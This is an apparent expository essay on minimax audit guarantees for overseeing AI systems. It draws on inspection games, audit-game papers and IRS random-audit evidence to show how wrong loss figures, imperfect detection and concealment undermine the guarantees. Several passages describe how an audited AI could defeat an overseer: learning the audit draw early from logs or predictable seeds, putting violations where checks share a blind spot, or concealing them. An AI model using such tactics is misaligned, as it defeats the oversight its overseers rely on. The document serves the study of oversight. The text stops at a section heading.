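# Unmodeled actions and misspecified payoffs in minimax audit guarantees

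## What a minimax audit guarantee promises

A minimax audit guarantee is an upper limit on the average harm that a supervised party can do when its overseer can check only part of its work. The overseer selects its checks at random, using carefully chosen probabilities, and the limit holds against every kind of misbehavior that the overseer included in the calculation. The mathematics is about a century old, and its use for inspection dates from arms control studies of the early 1960s. Researchers have recently begun to apply games of this kind to artificial intelligence, where a single system can write far more code, or handle far more records, than people can review closely.

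*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes an inspectorate that verifies whether an operator keeps to agreed rules. The operator may have an interest in breaking them, and the inspectorate has resources for only partial verification. The paper distinguishes this from quality control, where faults are accidental rather than strategic. Factory inspectors who test one light bulb in fifty learn a good deal about the rest because defects occur at random, but an operator who can guess which containers the inspectors will open can take material from the others.

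Blocki, Christin and colleagues study this kind of contest in *Audit Games* (2013), with in mind a hospital that checks its employees' access to patient records. In an audit game applied to AI, an overseer chooses what to check and an AI (or other audited party) chooses how to behave. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) sets up such a game between two models trained together, a solver that does the work and an auditor that checks it, and takes its basic formula from the older inspection literature.

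### Two violations and one audit

The overseer writes the game as a loss table. Each row is an audit the overseer could carry out, each column is something the AI could do, and each entry is the loss the overseer expects from that pair. A modeled action is a behavior that has its own column.

Suppose the AI can commit one of two violations each day. Violation A, perhaps planting a security hole in a program, causes the overseer a loss of 6 if nobody finds it. Violation B, perhaps falsifying a test report, causes a loss of 3. The overseer has time for one audit a day and must aim it at A or B. An audit aimed at the violation the AI commits catches it in time to prevent any loss.

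| | AI commits A | AI commits B |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer audits for A | 0 | 3 |
| Overseer audits for B | 6 | 0 |

A column for good behavior would hold two zeros and would change nothing in what follows, since there is no loss there to limit.

An overseer who audits for A every day loses 3 if the AI commits B. Auditing for B every day is worse, because the overseer loses 6 if the AI commits A. The best fixed routine is therefore to audit for A every day, which limits the loss to 3.

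Now let the overseer draw lots each morning, auditing for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. Violation A escapes whenever the audit went to B, so its expected loss is 6(1 − p). Violation B escapes whenever the audit went to A, for an expected loss of 3p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, and the larger of the two is as small as it can be where they meet:

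6(1 − p) = 3p, which gives p = 2/3 and an expected loss of 2 on either side.

| Probability of auditing for A | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3/4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The overseer's audit policy is the set of probabilities with which it chooses among its audits. The minimax value, 2, is the smallest worst-case expected loss that any audit policy can achieve over the modeled actions.

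Randomizing helps because a fixed routine leaves one of the violations safe to commit. The probabilities matter, though, since a fair coin has a worst-case expected loss of 3, no better than auditing for A every day. The 2/3 policy misses A one time in three and B two times in three, and since the loss from A is twice the loss from B, the expected losses are equal. With losses a and b in place of 6 and 3, the same steps give a probability of a/(a + b) for auditing the first violation and a value of ab/(a + b).

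The 2 is an average. On any one day the loss is 0, 3 or 6, and an AI that commits A every day causes the full loss of 6 on about one day in three. Over a hundred days, with a fresh draw each morning, the expected total loss is at most 200, but unlucky draws can push the actual total higher.

### Von Neumann's theorem

For a table of any size, write x for the audit policy, with xᵢ the probability of audit i, and L(i, j) for the entry in row i and column j. The minimax value is

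v = min over x of max over j of Σᵢ xᵢ L(i, j).

The sum is the overseer's expected loss when the AI takes action j. The maximum is the largest expected loss that any of the AI's actions can cause under a given policy, and the minimum is taken over policies to find the one that makes this loss smallest.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that this number is the same whichever side commits to its probabilities first, provided both sides may randomize. The result is surprising because the overseer commits first in the formula, which seems to put it at a disadvantage. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) explains this intuition before stating the theorem. In the example, if the AI commits first, its strongest mixture is A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. An audit for A then leaves an expected loss of 2/3 × 3 = 2, and an audit for B leaves 1/3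 × 6 = 2, so the overseer cannot get below 2 even when it responds to the AI's probabilities.

The ceiling follows from the arithmetic alone, which put both columns at 2. The theorem adds that no other policy would lower it, and that the overseer would gain nothing in the worst case by keeping its probabilities secret, so it can publish the 2/3. Blocki and colleagues want audit mechanisms in general to work without secrecy, on the principle that a cryptographic algorithm should be secure even when everyone knows how it works.

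Freund and Schapire explain that the row player (here the overseer) has a strategy whose loss is at most v, whatever strategy the column player uses. The bound requires no assumption about the column player's goals, so it holds whether the AI is hostile, confused or pursuing a purpose nobody has guessed. If the AI mostly behaves well, the overseer's loss will be much less than v.

This is a strong property, and it is easy to hear more in it than is there. "Whatever the AI does" means "whichever column it picks". The AI may also mix columns by lot, but the expected loss from a mixture is a weighted average of the losses from its columns and so cannot exceed the largest of them. That is why the formula can take the columns one at a time. The usual method of computing the policy, linear programming, has the same structure. It looks for the smallest v that satisfies one inequality per column,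 and the example has two of them:

6(1 − p) ≤ v and 3p ≤ v.

An unmodeled action contributes no inequality, and v sets no limit on what it costs.

### What the number 2 rests on

Freund and Schapire mention that one difficulty with the classical advice to play a minimax strategy is that the table may be unknown. This is close to normal for someone auditing an AI system, because the columns include only the actions that someone thought the AI could take. For example, the table has no column for an AI that commits both A and B on the same day. The 6 and the 3 are also estimates, and the audit probability depends on their ratio, so an error in either can misdirect the audits as well as misstate the loss.

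The two zeros are correct only if an audit aimed at the right violation always recognizes it, and does so early enough to prevent the harm. Theorists often assume the first of these conditions. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) assumes that an inspection made at the moment of a violation catches it with certainty, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves noisy or partial verification to future work. If the detection rate (the probability that an audit of a violation recognizes it as one) is below 1, both zeros should be replaced with positive numbers.

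The guarantee also depends on timing, which the table does not show. The AI may know the probabilities, but it must not know the day's draw before it acts. If it does, it commits B on the two days in three when the audit goes to A, and the overseer loses 3. On the remaining days it commits A, and the overseer loses 6. The average loss is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, which is twice the supposed ceiling and worse than the 3 the overseer could have had by auditing for A every day.

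Von Stengel pictures the proper arrangement as a roulette wheel that determines, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection happens, and is spun at the same moment the other side makes its choice. If the draw is done in software, the AI might learn the result early by reading a log file that lists the day's audits, or by predicting the random numbers if their seed is predictable. Making the draw only after the AI has finished its work stops most such leaks, provided an audit at that stage can still prevent the loss.

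### A ceiling on losses and a claim about behavior

A worst-case bound assumes that the AI may violate and limits the resulting loss. People easily read it as also guaranteeing deterrence, meaning that the AI will not violate because auditing makes violating worse for it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* applies the same test to inspections in general, treating them as a deterrent when the inspectee can expect to gain less from illegal than from legal behavior.

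The loss table can't settle that comparison because it lists the overseer's losses, not the AI's gains. Under the 2/3 policy, violation B escapes detection two times in three. Whether those odds deter the AI depends on what it would gain from an undetected B and lose from a detected one. The same policy could deter one AI completely and another not at all, and the ceiling would be 2 in both cases.

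Avenhaus and Krieger draw this line for nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. If they assume that the operator violates and treat the game as zero-sum (one side's loss is the other's gain), the best inspection plan depends only on technical parameters such as detection probabilities. To study whether inspections deter violations, they also need what they call political parameters, utilities for the operator's gains and losses when a violation succeeds or fails. They write that in many applications one can estimate these "only very roughly or not at all", which is one reason they started with models that don't use them. A required detection probability can stand in for a single state's utilities, but not for those of several states with different incentives. They recall that when administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency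 tried to use one for several states anyway, the statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem."

The worst-case approach is the older of the two in inspection theory. In the RAND memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger call this probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis restate the problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector can search at k of n stages, and the smuggler, who learns of each search as it happens, can act at one stage at most. The game is zero-sum, so its solution limits what the smuggler can achieve by any choice of timing.

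Four years later, Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the zero-sum assumption. There is good reason to drop it, because a caught violation is usually bad for the inspector too. It means that inspection failed to deter the violation. Maschler let the inspector announce the inspection probabilities in advance. The other party can hardly announce that it will cheat, because it has promised to comply. A game in which one side commits to a strategy and the other then responds is a Stackelberg game, and inspection theorists call this form inspector leadership.

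*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys a subject that had by then spread from disarmament to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and it gives leadership a prominent place. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter of Avenhaus and Canty's textbook on data verification, argues for taking deterrence seriously because the inspectee in practice behaves legally in the vast majority of cases, and a theory that presumes violation cannot explain why.

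The two aims can require different policies. The smallest case of von Stengel's non-zero-sum game has two days, one inspection and an inspectee who wants to commit one violation. Suppose an uncaught violation gives the inspectee a payoff of 1 and the inspector −1, while a caught violation gives the inspectee −1 and the inspector −1/2. If the inspector inspects on day one and finds nothing, the inspectee can violate safely on day two, but if the inspector saves the inspection, the inspectee will not violate on day two. The inspector therefore only has to choose the probability p of inspecting on day one.

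To deter a violation on day one, the inspector sets p using the inspectee's payoffs. Waiting is worth p to the inspectee, because day two is uninspected with probability p. Violating at once is worth (1 − p) − p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, so a p slightly above 1/3 makes waiting the better choice. To limit the worst case, the inspector considers only its own losses, which are p if the inspectee waits and p/2 + (1 − p) if the inspectee violates at once. These are equal at p = 2/3.

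| Probability of inspecting on day one | Inspector's expected loss if the inspectee waits | Inspector's expected loss if the inspectee violates on day one |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (deterrence) | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 2/3 (worst case) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The deterrence policy halves the inspector's loss if the inspectee's payoffs are as stated, but if the inspectee violates on day one regardless, the loss is 5/6, which is more than it ever is under the worst-case policy. Von Stengel proves that the worst-case policy's probability is also higher than the deterrence policy's in longer games, as long as there are fewer inspections than days.

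The model of Blocki and colleagues belongs on the deterrence side of this divide, although it resembles the example with A and B. Their defender can audit one of n targets and commits to an audit probability for each and to a fine for offenders. The adversary then attacks the target that is best for it, given its utilities when an audit catches it and when none does. For each target, the computation finds the probabilities and fine that are best for the defender among those that make that target the adversary's favorite. The best result over all targets becomes the policy. That result counts only the loss at the favorite target, whereas the minimax calculation limits the loss in every column, including columns that a sensible adversary would never choose. In Blocki and colleagues' solution, the other targets may carry much larger losses, and the defender relies on its estimate of the adversary's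 utilities to keep the attack away from them.

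## Wrong loss figures and violations the audit misses

The ceiling of 2 in the example with violations A and B depends on two estimates of harm and on two zeros that assume perfect audits. A short proof limits how much wrong harm estimates can raise the ceiling. The same proof covers wrong zeros, but a zero can be wrong by as much as the harm itself, and overseers have more trouble noticing that error.

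### How far an error in the loss figures can spread

Suppose the overseer computes its policy from a loss table L, the true losses form a table L′, and no entry of L is wrong by more than e. Take any audit policy x and any column j. The true expected loss differs from the computed one by

Σᵢ xᵢ [L′(i, j) − L(i, j)].

Each bracket lies between −e and e, and the probabilities xᵢ add up to 1, so the sum also lies between −e and e. This means no column's expected loss changes by more than e. The largest expected loss, which is the policy's worst-case loss, therefore can't change by more than e either.

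The minimax value also changes by at most e. The policy that achieves v in the computed table has a worst case of at most v + e in the true one, so the true value v′ is at most v + e. The same argument with the tables swapped gives v ≤ v′ + e. An overseer who never discovers the error therefore loses at most v + e in expectation. No policy could guarantee an expected loss below v − e in the true table, so the old policy's worst case is at most 2e worse than the best achievable.

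Suppose the true loss from violation B is 4 rather than 3, so that e = 1. Under the 2/3 policy, the expected loss from A is still 2, but B escapes two times in three, so its expected loss is now 4 × 2/3 = 2.67. If the overseer learns the true figure and solves the game again, it audits for A with probability 6/10 and the value is 24/10 = 2.4. Both results exceed the original 2 by less than 1, because the error only matters when B occurs on a day the overseer audits for A.

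An overestimate does less harm. If B's true loss is 2, the 2/3 policy still has a worst case of 2, so the ceiling holds, although a better policy would lower the worst case to 1.5. An overseer who mainly wants the ceiling to hold can enter the highest loss it considers plausible and accept some misdirected audits.

The bound is reassuring only when e is small. If A actually causes a loss of 60, the 2/3 policy has a worst-case loss of 20. The re-solved policy audits for A about 95 percent of the time and has a worst-case loss of 2.86. Nearly all of the loss under the 2/3 policy therefore comes from allocating audits badly, which the overseer could have avoided with a better estimate of the loss from A.

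### Putting missed violations into the table

If an audit for A detects the violation at rate d, the expected loss is 6(1 − d), where the table had 0. A failure of detection is therefore an error in a table entry, and the proof applies to it. But at d = 0 the error is 6, the full harm of the violation. The error is also easy to overlook, because people who doubt their loss figures tend to vary them by some percentage, which leaves an entry of 0 unchanged.

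An attack on A causes a loss of 6 unless the overseer audits for A and recognizes the attack. The expected loss is therefore 6(1 − pd), where p is again the probability of auditing for A and d is the probability that such an audit recognizes the attack. In this example, p stays at 2/3, and the overseer's audits recognize A half the time and B 90% of the time.

| Detection rates in the calculation | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Worst case |
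|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B (the true rates) | 4 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 0.7 for both (their average) | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The true worst case is twice the original ceiling. An overseer who knows only that its audits succeed 70 percent of the time on average will expect 3.2, which is still too low.

Solving the game again with the true rates means finding the p at which the two losses meet:

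6(1 − 0.5p) = 3(1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

The best policy is now to audit for A every day (p = 1), which gives an expected loss of 3 whether the violation is A or B. Randomizing, which lowered the ceiling from 3 to 2, no longer helps because audits of A are so unreliable that the overseer needs all of them. If the overseer solves the game with the average rate instead, it audits for A about 81 percent of the time and expects a ceiling of 2.6, but the true worst case of that policy is 3.57.

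The average also misleads an overseer who wants to improve its audits. Raising the detection rate for A from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the value from 3 to 2.74. Raising the rate for B from 0.9 to 1 raises the average by the same amount but leaves the value at 3, because the best policy never audits for B.

No audit policy can reduce the expected loss from A below 6(1 − d), which is the loss when every audit goes to A. At a detection rate of 0.2, that minimum is 4.8, and buying more audits of the same quality doesn't lower it.

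### The violation that audits catch least

In the example, the AI's most damaging choice is A partly because A does more harm. When several violations do equal harm and the overseer audits them equally often, the one with the lowest detection rate causes the greatest expected loss. The same is true within a single category, such as "planting a security hole", which covers many acts. If a test set has equal numbers of crude and subtle holes, a detection rate of 0.5 could mean that auditors recognize nine in ten crude holes and one in ten subtle ones. An AI that plants only subtle holes then causes an expected loss of 6(1 − 2/3 × 0.1) = 5.6 under the 2/3 policy, and 5.4 even if the overseer audits for A every day.

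Avenhaus and colleagues built this choice into inspection theory by treating an inspection as a statistical test, with the difference that the other side chooses what the test has to find. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarizes their result. The inspector selects a test δ, and an inspectee who has decided to violate selects a way ω of doing so. Whatever the test, the inspectee chooses the ω with the highest probability of escaping it, written β(δ, ω). The miss rate in equilibrium is therefore

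β(α) = min over δ of max over ω of β(δ, ω),

which has the form of the minimax value itself. The α is the probability of a false alarm, and it has to appear because an inspector who accuses everybody misses nobody. A detection rate means little unless one also knows how much innocent work the auditor flags to achieve it.

Bahamondes and Dahan (2023), in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*, solve a large game of this kind exactly. In their motivating case, police inspect warehouses where a criminal organization may have stored drugs or weapons. Each location has its own detection rate and a limited capacity, and the police can inspect only so many locations at once. They want to minimize the expected number of items they miss. In a location they inspect, that number is the number of items hidden there times one minus the detection rate, and in a location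 they don't inspect, it is the full number hidden there. There are too many possible combinations of inspections to list, but Bahamondes and Dahan show that the police can work out how often to inspect each location. The police can then build a schedule of joint inspections with those frequencies in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of locations.

In the smallest case, with one item, two warehouses and one inspection, the police make the item equally likely to be found in either warehouse by inspecting more often where they search less well. With detection rates of 0.5 and 0.9, they inspect the difficult warehouse 64 percent of the time, and the item escapes with probability 0.68. If both rates were 0.7, the probability would be 0.65. The gap is smaller than in the table above because here the police know the separate rates and adjust to them. The proof assumes those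 rates are correct, so if one is wrong, the item is again less likely to be found in one warehouse than in the other, which the game was meant to prevent.

### Checks that share a blind spot

How much additional checks improve an audit depends on whether they miss the same violations. If three checks each recognize 90 percent of violations and their misses are independent, a violation gets past all of them with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If all three miss the same violations, 1 in 10 gets past. Each check's detection rate, measured separately, is 90 percent in both cases.

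Partial overlap in what the checks miss is nearly as bad as full overlap. Suppose each of three checks misses 10 percent of violations, and 5 percent of violations are invisible to all three. If the checks fail independently on the rest, about 1 violation in 20 escapes, compared with 1 in 1,000 if all their misses were independent. A fourth or fifth check of the same type would hardly change this. Three copies of one AI model reading the same log are likely to overlap in this way, as are three people trained from the same checklist.

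These figures also apply only to violations that occur at random. An AI that has learned where the three checks share a blind spot can put every violation there, and the checks will then catch none of them.

Bahamondes and Dahan assume that inspections at different locations fail independently. Their result depends on this less than it seems to, because the expected total loss is the sum of the expected losses at each location even when failures are correlated. Correlation would make days with very large losses more common without changing the average. It does change the average when several checks examine the same violation, as in *Governing AI Forgetting*, where Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) study a regulator that verifies whether a company has removed people's data from a trained AI model. The model retains the data's influence even after the stored records are deleted, and tests for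 that influence give only statistical answers. The auditor runs several tests and declares a violation if any one of them fails. Lin and colleagues assume the tests are independent, so the chance that a violation passes all of them shrinks by a constant factor with each test. The rule also makes false alarms more likely. If three independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of flagging an innocent company, the auditor will wrongly accuse it about 14 percent of the time.

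The most surprising result from Lin and colleagues is that the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase. The more requests there are, the more the company loses by removing data thoroughly, so it removes the data less thoroughly and the violation becomes easier to detect. This result assumes that the company can choose only how much to violate, and a party that can also choose how to violate may respond to the same pressure with a violation that is harder to detect. The result is also derived from how the company weighs accuracy against fines, so it describes behavior and does not give an upper bound on losses.

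### Why a missed violation looks like compliance

All of these calculations need a value for d, and audit records are a poor source for it because an auditor who misses a violation records the work as clean. Suppose an overseer audits for A 1,000 times, the AI commits A in 100 of those cases, and the auditors recognize 50. The records will contain 50 violations and 950 clean results, of which 50 are false. To compute d, the overseer would have to divide the 50 violations caught by the 100 that occurred, but the records don't show that there were 100.

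An overseer can use a second review to look for the missing cases, and this works if the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's. In the earlier example of crude and subtle security holes, with 50 of each, the first reviewer recognizes 45 crude holes and 5 subtle ones. A second reviewer with the same skills, working separately, would recognize about 41 of those 50, so the overseer would estimate the reviewers' detection rate at 41/50, or 0.82, when the true rate is 0.5. The estimate is too high because most of the holes the first reviewer caught were crude ones, which the second reviewer also finds easy. Planting known violations to see whether reviewers recognize them avoids this error, but it measures the detection rate only for violations that the overseer knows how to invent.

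The error can grow over time. If the AI gradually replaces crude holes with the same number of subtle ones, recorded violations fall by almost nine tenths. The overseer could easily mistake this for better behavior and audit less. A detection rate measured on an older system may also be too high for a newer one. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening in frontier models.

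### What random tax audits missed

Tax enforcement is a rare case where evidence from outside the audits later showed what the auditors had missed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual taxpayers to estimate how much income goes unreported. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The sample deliberately included many high earners, 12,003 of them from the top 1 percent. The study counts both honest mistakes and deliberate cheating as evasion, because audits rarely establish which occurred.

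The auditors found that 4.0 percent of true income had gone unreported. The rate was between 4 and 5 percent through most of the income distribution, then fell to 0.6 percent among the top 0.01 percent of earners. If these figures are accurate, the richest taxpayers underreported the smallest share of their income.

The IRS's targeted audits contradict the estimate of top-end evasion from its random audits. Between 2007 and 2013, the targeted audits reached about 17 percent of the top 0.01 percent each year, and auditors recommended an average of $967 million a year in additional tax from that group. Even if everyone the IRS did not audit had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2 percent of the tax it owed, compared with the less than 0.05 percent implied by the random audits.

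Part of the difference came from offshore accounts. In 2008 the US government began to pursue foreign banks for records of Americans' hidden accounts, and in 2009 it let account holders come forward, pay penalties and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched 50,020 participants in the disclosure programs to their tax returns. They added 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011, most of whom had probably been evading tax on it. In random audits before they came forward, auditors had checked 98 of the program participants for undeclared foreign accounts and flagged fewer than five. The measured detection rate for this type of evasion was therefore at most about 4 percent.

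That figure comes from a small sample and leaves out anyone who had nothing left to disclose after an audit caught them. Guyton and colleagues therefore made a broader comparison and found that nearly 7 percent of the top 0.01 percent of earners appear on one of the two lists. That is far more than would be expected from the random audits, even though the lists include only people who came forward.

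The other large gap was in partnerships and S corporations, private businesses whose owners pay tax on the profits through their own returns. These businesses supply about 45 percent of the highest earners' reported income. Auditors who examined an owner seldom also examined the business, so they usually had to accept its profit figure. They found 4.6 percent of this income unreported, compared with 37 percent for sole proprietors, whose business accounts they did examine. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5 percent unreported.

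Even those direct audits seem to have missed some underreporting. In large S corporations with owners in the top 0.1 percent, auditors found only about 5 percent unreported. Yet wealthy owners of large S corporations were the most likely to use a scheme called micro-captive insurance, in which a business deducts "premiums" that it pays to an offshore insurer with the same owner. These owners may have been honest in everything else, but Guyton and colleagues think it at least as plausible that the audits missed a good deal, and they treat the 19.5 percent as a lower bound.

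None of this is an argument against choosing taxpayers at random. In *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) attribute the failures to the procedures auditors followed after the selection. Random selection prevents taxpayers from predicting whether they will be audited, but it doesn't help an auditor who lacks the foreign bank's records.

### The corrected figures and the argument over them

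No one has a random sample in which auditors found all the evasion, so Guyton and colleagues estimated what auditors missed under three sets of assumptions. In the middle set, for example, they assumed that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007 and hid 95 percent of it, and that owners failed to report 20 percent of business income from partnerships and S corporations.

| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
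|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported share of the top 1 percent's true income | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1 percent's share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

The corrections raise total unreported income by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.29, so an official who checked the random audits against that total would think them fairly accurate. But under the middle estimate, the audits missed most of what the top 1 percent concealed, and the stakes for each case are highest in that group.

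Later evidence partly supports the offshore half of the estimate. Foreign banks began reporting American accounts to the IRS under a law that took effect in 2014, and an analysis of their reports attributes about 33 percent of the wealth in havens to the top 0.01 percent of earners, close to the 36 percent assumed in the middle estimate. The private-business half is less secure, because the IRS last audited a random sample of partnerships in 1982.

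Officials already correct for missed evasion with detection-controlled estimation, which compares auditors with one another. Reck and colleagues report that the most thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as the average auditor. If the IRS assigns cases more or less at random, the difference must come from the auditors, and officials can use the thorough auditors' results to estimate what the others missed. In an invented example from Reck and colleagues, one auditor in ten finds all the evasion in their cases and the other nine find 20 percent. Together they find 28 percent of all evasion, so officials should multiply the detected total by about 3.6.

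The method assumes that the best auditors miss nothing. If thorough auditors in the illustration instead found half of all evasion, the rest found 10 percent, and the true amount of evasion were twice as large, every auditor would report the same amount as before. Officials would again multiply by 3.6, but the right factor would be 7.1. Comparing auditors can't distinguish the two situations. Guyton and colleagues conclude that offshore evasion was a shared blind spot of this kind, because even the most thorough auditors lacked the information they needed.

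The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued in 2021 that an early version of the study overstated evasion by the rich. That version had scaled up detected evasion by much the same multiplier for everyone with a given type of income. Auten and Splinter pointed out that a taxpayer with a large detected amount has probably already met a thorough auditor, so that amount needs a smaller multiplier. According to Reck and colleagues, they did not dispute that random audits miss much evasion at the top, or that foreign accounts and private businesses account for a good part of it.

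Reck and colleagues replied that the opposite error also occurs, since a rich evader who met a careless auditor receives too small a multiplier and may not even appear in the top group. They also tried Auten and Splinter's multipliers, which run from 8 for taxpayers with very little detected evasion down to 1 for those with the most. These multipliers lowered the estimate for the top 1 percent. Reck and colleagues acknowledged that their original method might give too high an estimate at the very top, but objected that Auten and Splinter had chosen their multipliers without empirical grounds.

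The 2025 version of the study no longer relies on the disputed multipliers. It allocates the extra evasion to income groups under three assumptions, and the choice among them changes the estimated rate for the top 0.1 percent by about 10 percentage points. With this evasion included, the top 1 percent accounts for 21.9 to 39.4 percent of unreported income. Auten and Splinter later estimated about 18 percent. The disagreement gives a reasonable idea of how much an overseer can learn from outside evidence. The disclosure programs showed fairly clearly that a detection rate everyone had relied on was close to zero, but not how much evasion had gone undetected.

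### How more audits can produce more concealment

The calculations so far treat a detection rate as a fixed property of an audit. Guyton and colleagues offer a model in which the audited party can lower it. They start from a standard account of tax evasion by Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in which a taxpayer weighs the tax saved by hiding income against the chance of a penalty, and they add the option of paying a fixed cost for concealment, such as a shell company. A taxpayer with income y chooses an amount e to hide and whether to conceal it (a = 1) or not (a = 0), so as to maximize

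(1 − q(a)) · u((1 − τ)y + τe − κa) + q(a) · u((1 − τ)y − τθe − κa).

Here τ is the tax rate, θ the penalty rate, κ the cost of concealment, and u the taxpayer's utility from the money that remains. The probability of detection, q(a), is the chance of an audit times the chance that the auditor finds the hidden income. Concealment lowers q(a).

A shell company costs about the same whether it hides a little income or a lot, so concealment is worth buying above some income level, provided that the share of income people want to hide doesn't fall toward zero as they get richer. Concealment also becomes more attractive if the tax authority runs more audits of a type that concealment defeats.

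A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how the second effect can make an overseer catch fewer violations by auditing more. Suppose a violator gains 100 if nobody notices and loses 100 if caught. Concealment takes 20 off the payoff either way and lowers the chance of being caught to 2 percent. If open violations have a 10 percent chance of detection, violating openly is worth 90 − 10 = 80 on average and concealment is worth 98 − 2 − 20 = 76, so the violator doesn't conceal. Now suppose the overseer doubles its ordinary audits, which raises the chance of detecting an open violation to 20 percent. Violating openly is then worth only 80 − 20 = 60, so the violator conceals, and the overseer's chance of catching the violation falls from 10 percent to 2 percent.

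The model can also explain why audits find so little evasion among the very rich. The audits understate evasion in each group by the amount hidden times the share auditors miss. If middle earners hid 10 percent of their income and auditors found half of it, the measured rate would be 5 percent. If the richest hid 15 percent and auditors found one twenty-fifth of it, the measured rate would be 0.6 percent, so measured evasion would fall with income while true evasion rose.

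The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Audit rates and participation in sophisticated schemes are both higher among the rich, as the model predicts. But the rich also have better advisers and more to gain, and Guyton and colleagues did not observe the same taxpayers before and after a change in audit rates. Their data provide much stronger evidence that concealment worked than that frequent audits encouraged it.

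The safe way to allow for concealment in an audit game is to give "A, concealed" its own column with a low detection rate, like the column for the subtle security hole that raised the value to 5.4. The auditor then doesn't have to estimate how much concealment would disadvantage the AI, because the minimax calculation limits the loss even if there is no disadvantage. That limit covers concealment only if someone thought to include the column.

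Some work on audits tries to achieve good outcomes even when the inspector is unreliable. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) considers a planner who repeatedly awards a resource, such as computing time, to one of K agents. The agents report how much they value it and may exaggerate. The planner can't charge them, knows nothing in advance about their true values, and can only audit a winner after the award. If audits are accurate, the paper's mechanism keeps the total value lost to misallocation below a fixed multiple of K², however many rounds there are, and the expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A 2026 revision extends the mechanism to audits with random noise and to audits whose results the agents can strategically distort.

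This is more than the minimax table offers, because the planner still does well even though the audited parties can interfere with the audit itself. But it requires a stronger assumption about the agents. Dai and colleagues deter exaggeration by worsening an agent's prospects in later rounds, and they prove their result for an equilibrium in which every agent tries to get as much of the resource's value as it can over the whole game. An agent that cared only about the current round would have no reason to report honestly.

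## Deterrence when the AI's utilities are misjudged

The minimax calculation does not use the AI's utilities, so misjudging them cannot invalidate the ceiling on loss. The utilities begin to matter when the overseer audits less than the worst case requires because it expects the AI to stay honest. The benefit can be large, since an AI that never violates causes no loss, but it depends on an estimate of the AI's utilities.

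### The audit rate that deters a violation

Let g be the AI's gain from a violation that nobody detects and c its cost if the overseer catches it. Complying brings 0. With audit probability p and detection rate d, the overseer catches a violation with probability pd, so violating is worth

(1 − pd)g − pd·c

to the AI on average. The AI complies if this is no more than 0, which means

pd ≥ g/(g + c).

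If g = 1 and c = 9, the threshold is 0.1. An overseer whose audits always detect the violation can deter the AI by checking one case in ten, and one whose audits detect it half the time must check one in five. Only the ratio of g to c matters, so the overseer needs to know how large the AI's loss from failure is relative to its gain from success, but doesn't need to define a unit of AI utility.

Suppose an undetected violation costs the overseer 100 and a detected one costs nothing.

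| Probability of catching a violation (pd) | Expected loss if g = 1 | Expected loss if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.11 | 0 | 89 |
| 0.17 | 0 | 83 |
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

If g is really 2, the threshold is 2/11, or about 0.18. Under a policy set just above 0.1, the AI then commits a violation at every opportunity instead of none, and the expected loss rises from 0 to about 90. An error of e in the loss table can raise the ceiling by at most e, but here an error of 1 in the AI's gain raises the loss by nearly 90. The worst-case calculation gives 89 for the second row whatever the value of g, but the overseer replaced that figure with 0 based on an estimate of g.

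Errors in c have the same effect. If the AI loses 4 rather than 9 when caught, the threshold is 0.2. If it loses nothing, the threshold is 1, and no audit rate deters it, because even certain detection only makes it indifferent.

It is unclear what an AI system has to lose from being caught. An employee caught snooping in patient records may lose a job and a reputation. An overseer can retrain an AI model, restrict it or shut it down, but these are penalties for the model only if it has aims they would frustrate. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month may have little at stake. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers create a penalty by giving an AI something it wants and withholding it if they notice the AI acting dangerously. The proposal relies on the AI's unintended wants being easy to satisfy, which the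 piece describes as quite plausible, and on the developers knowing what those wants are.

### Setting a punishment as well as an audit rate

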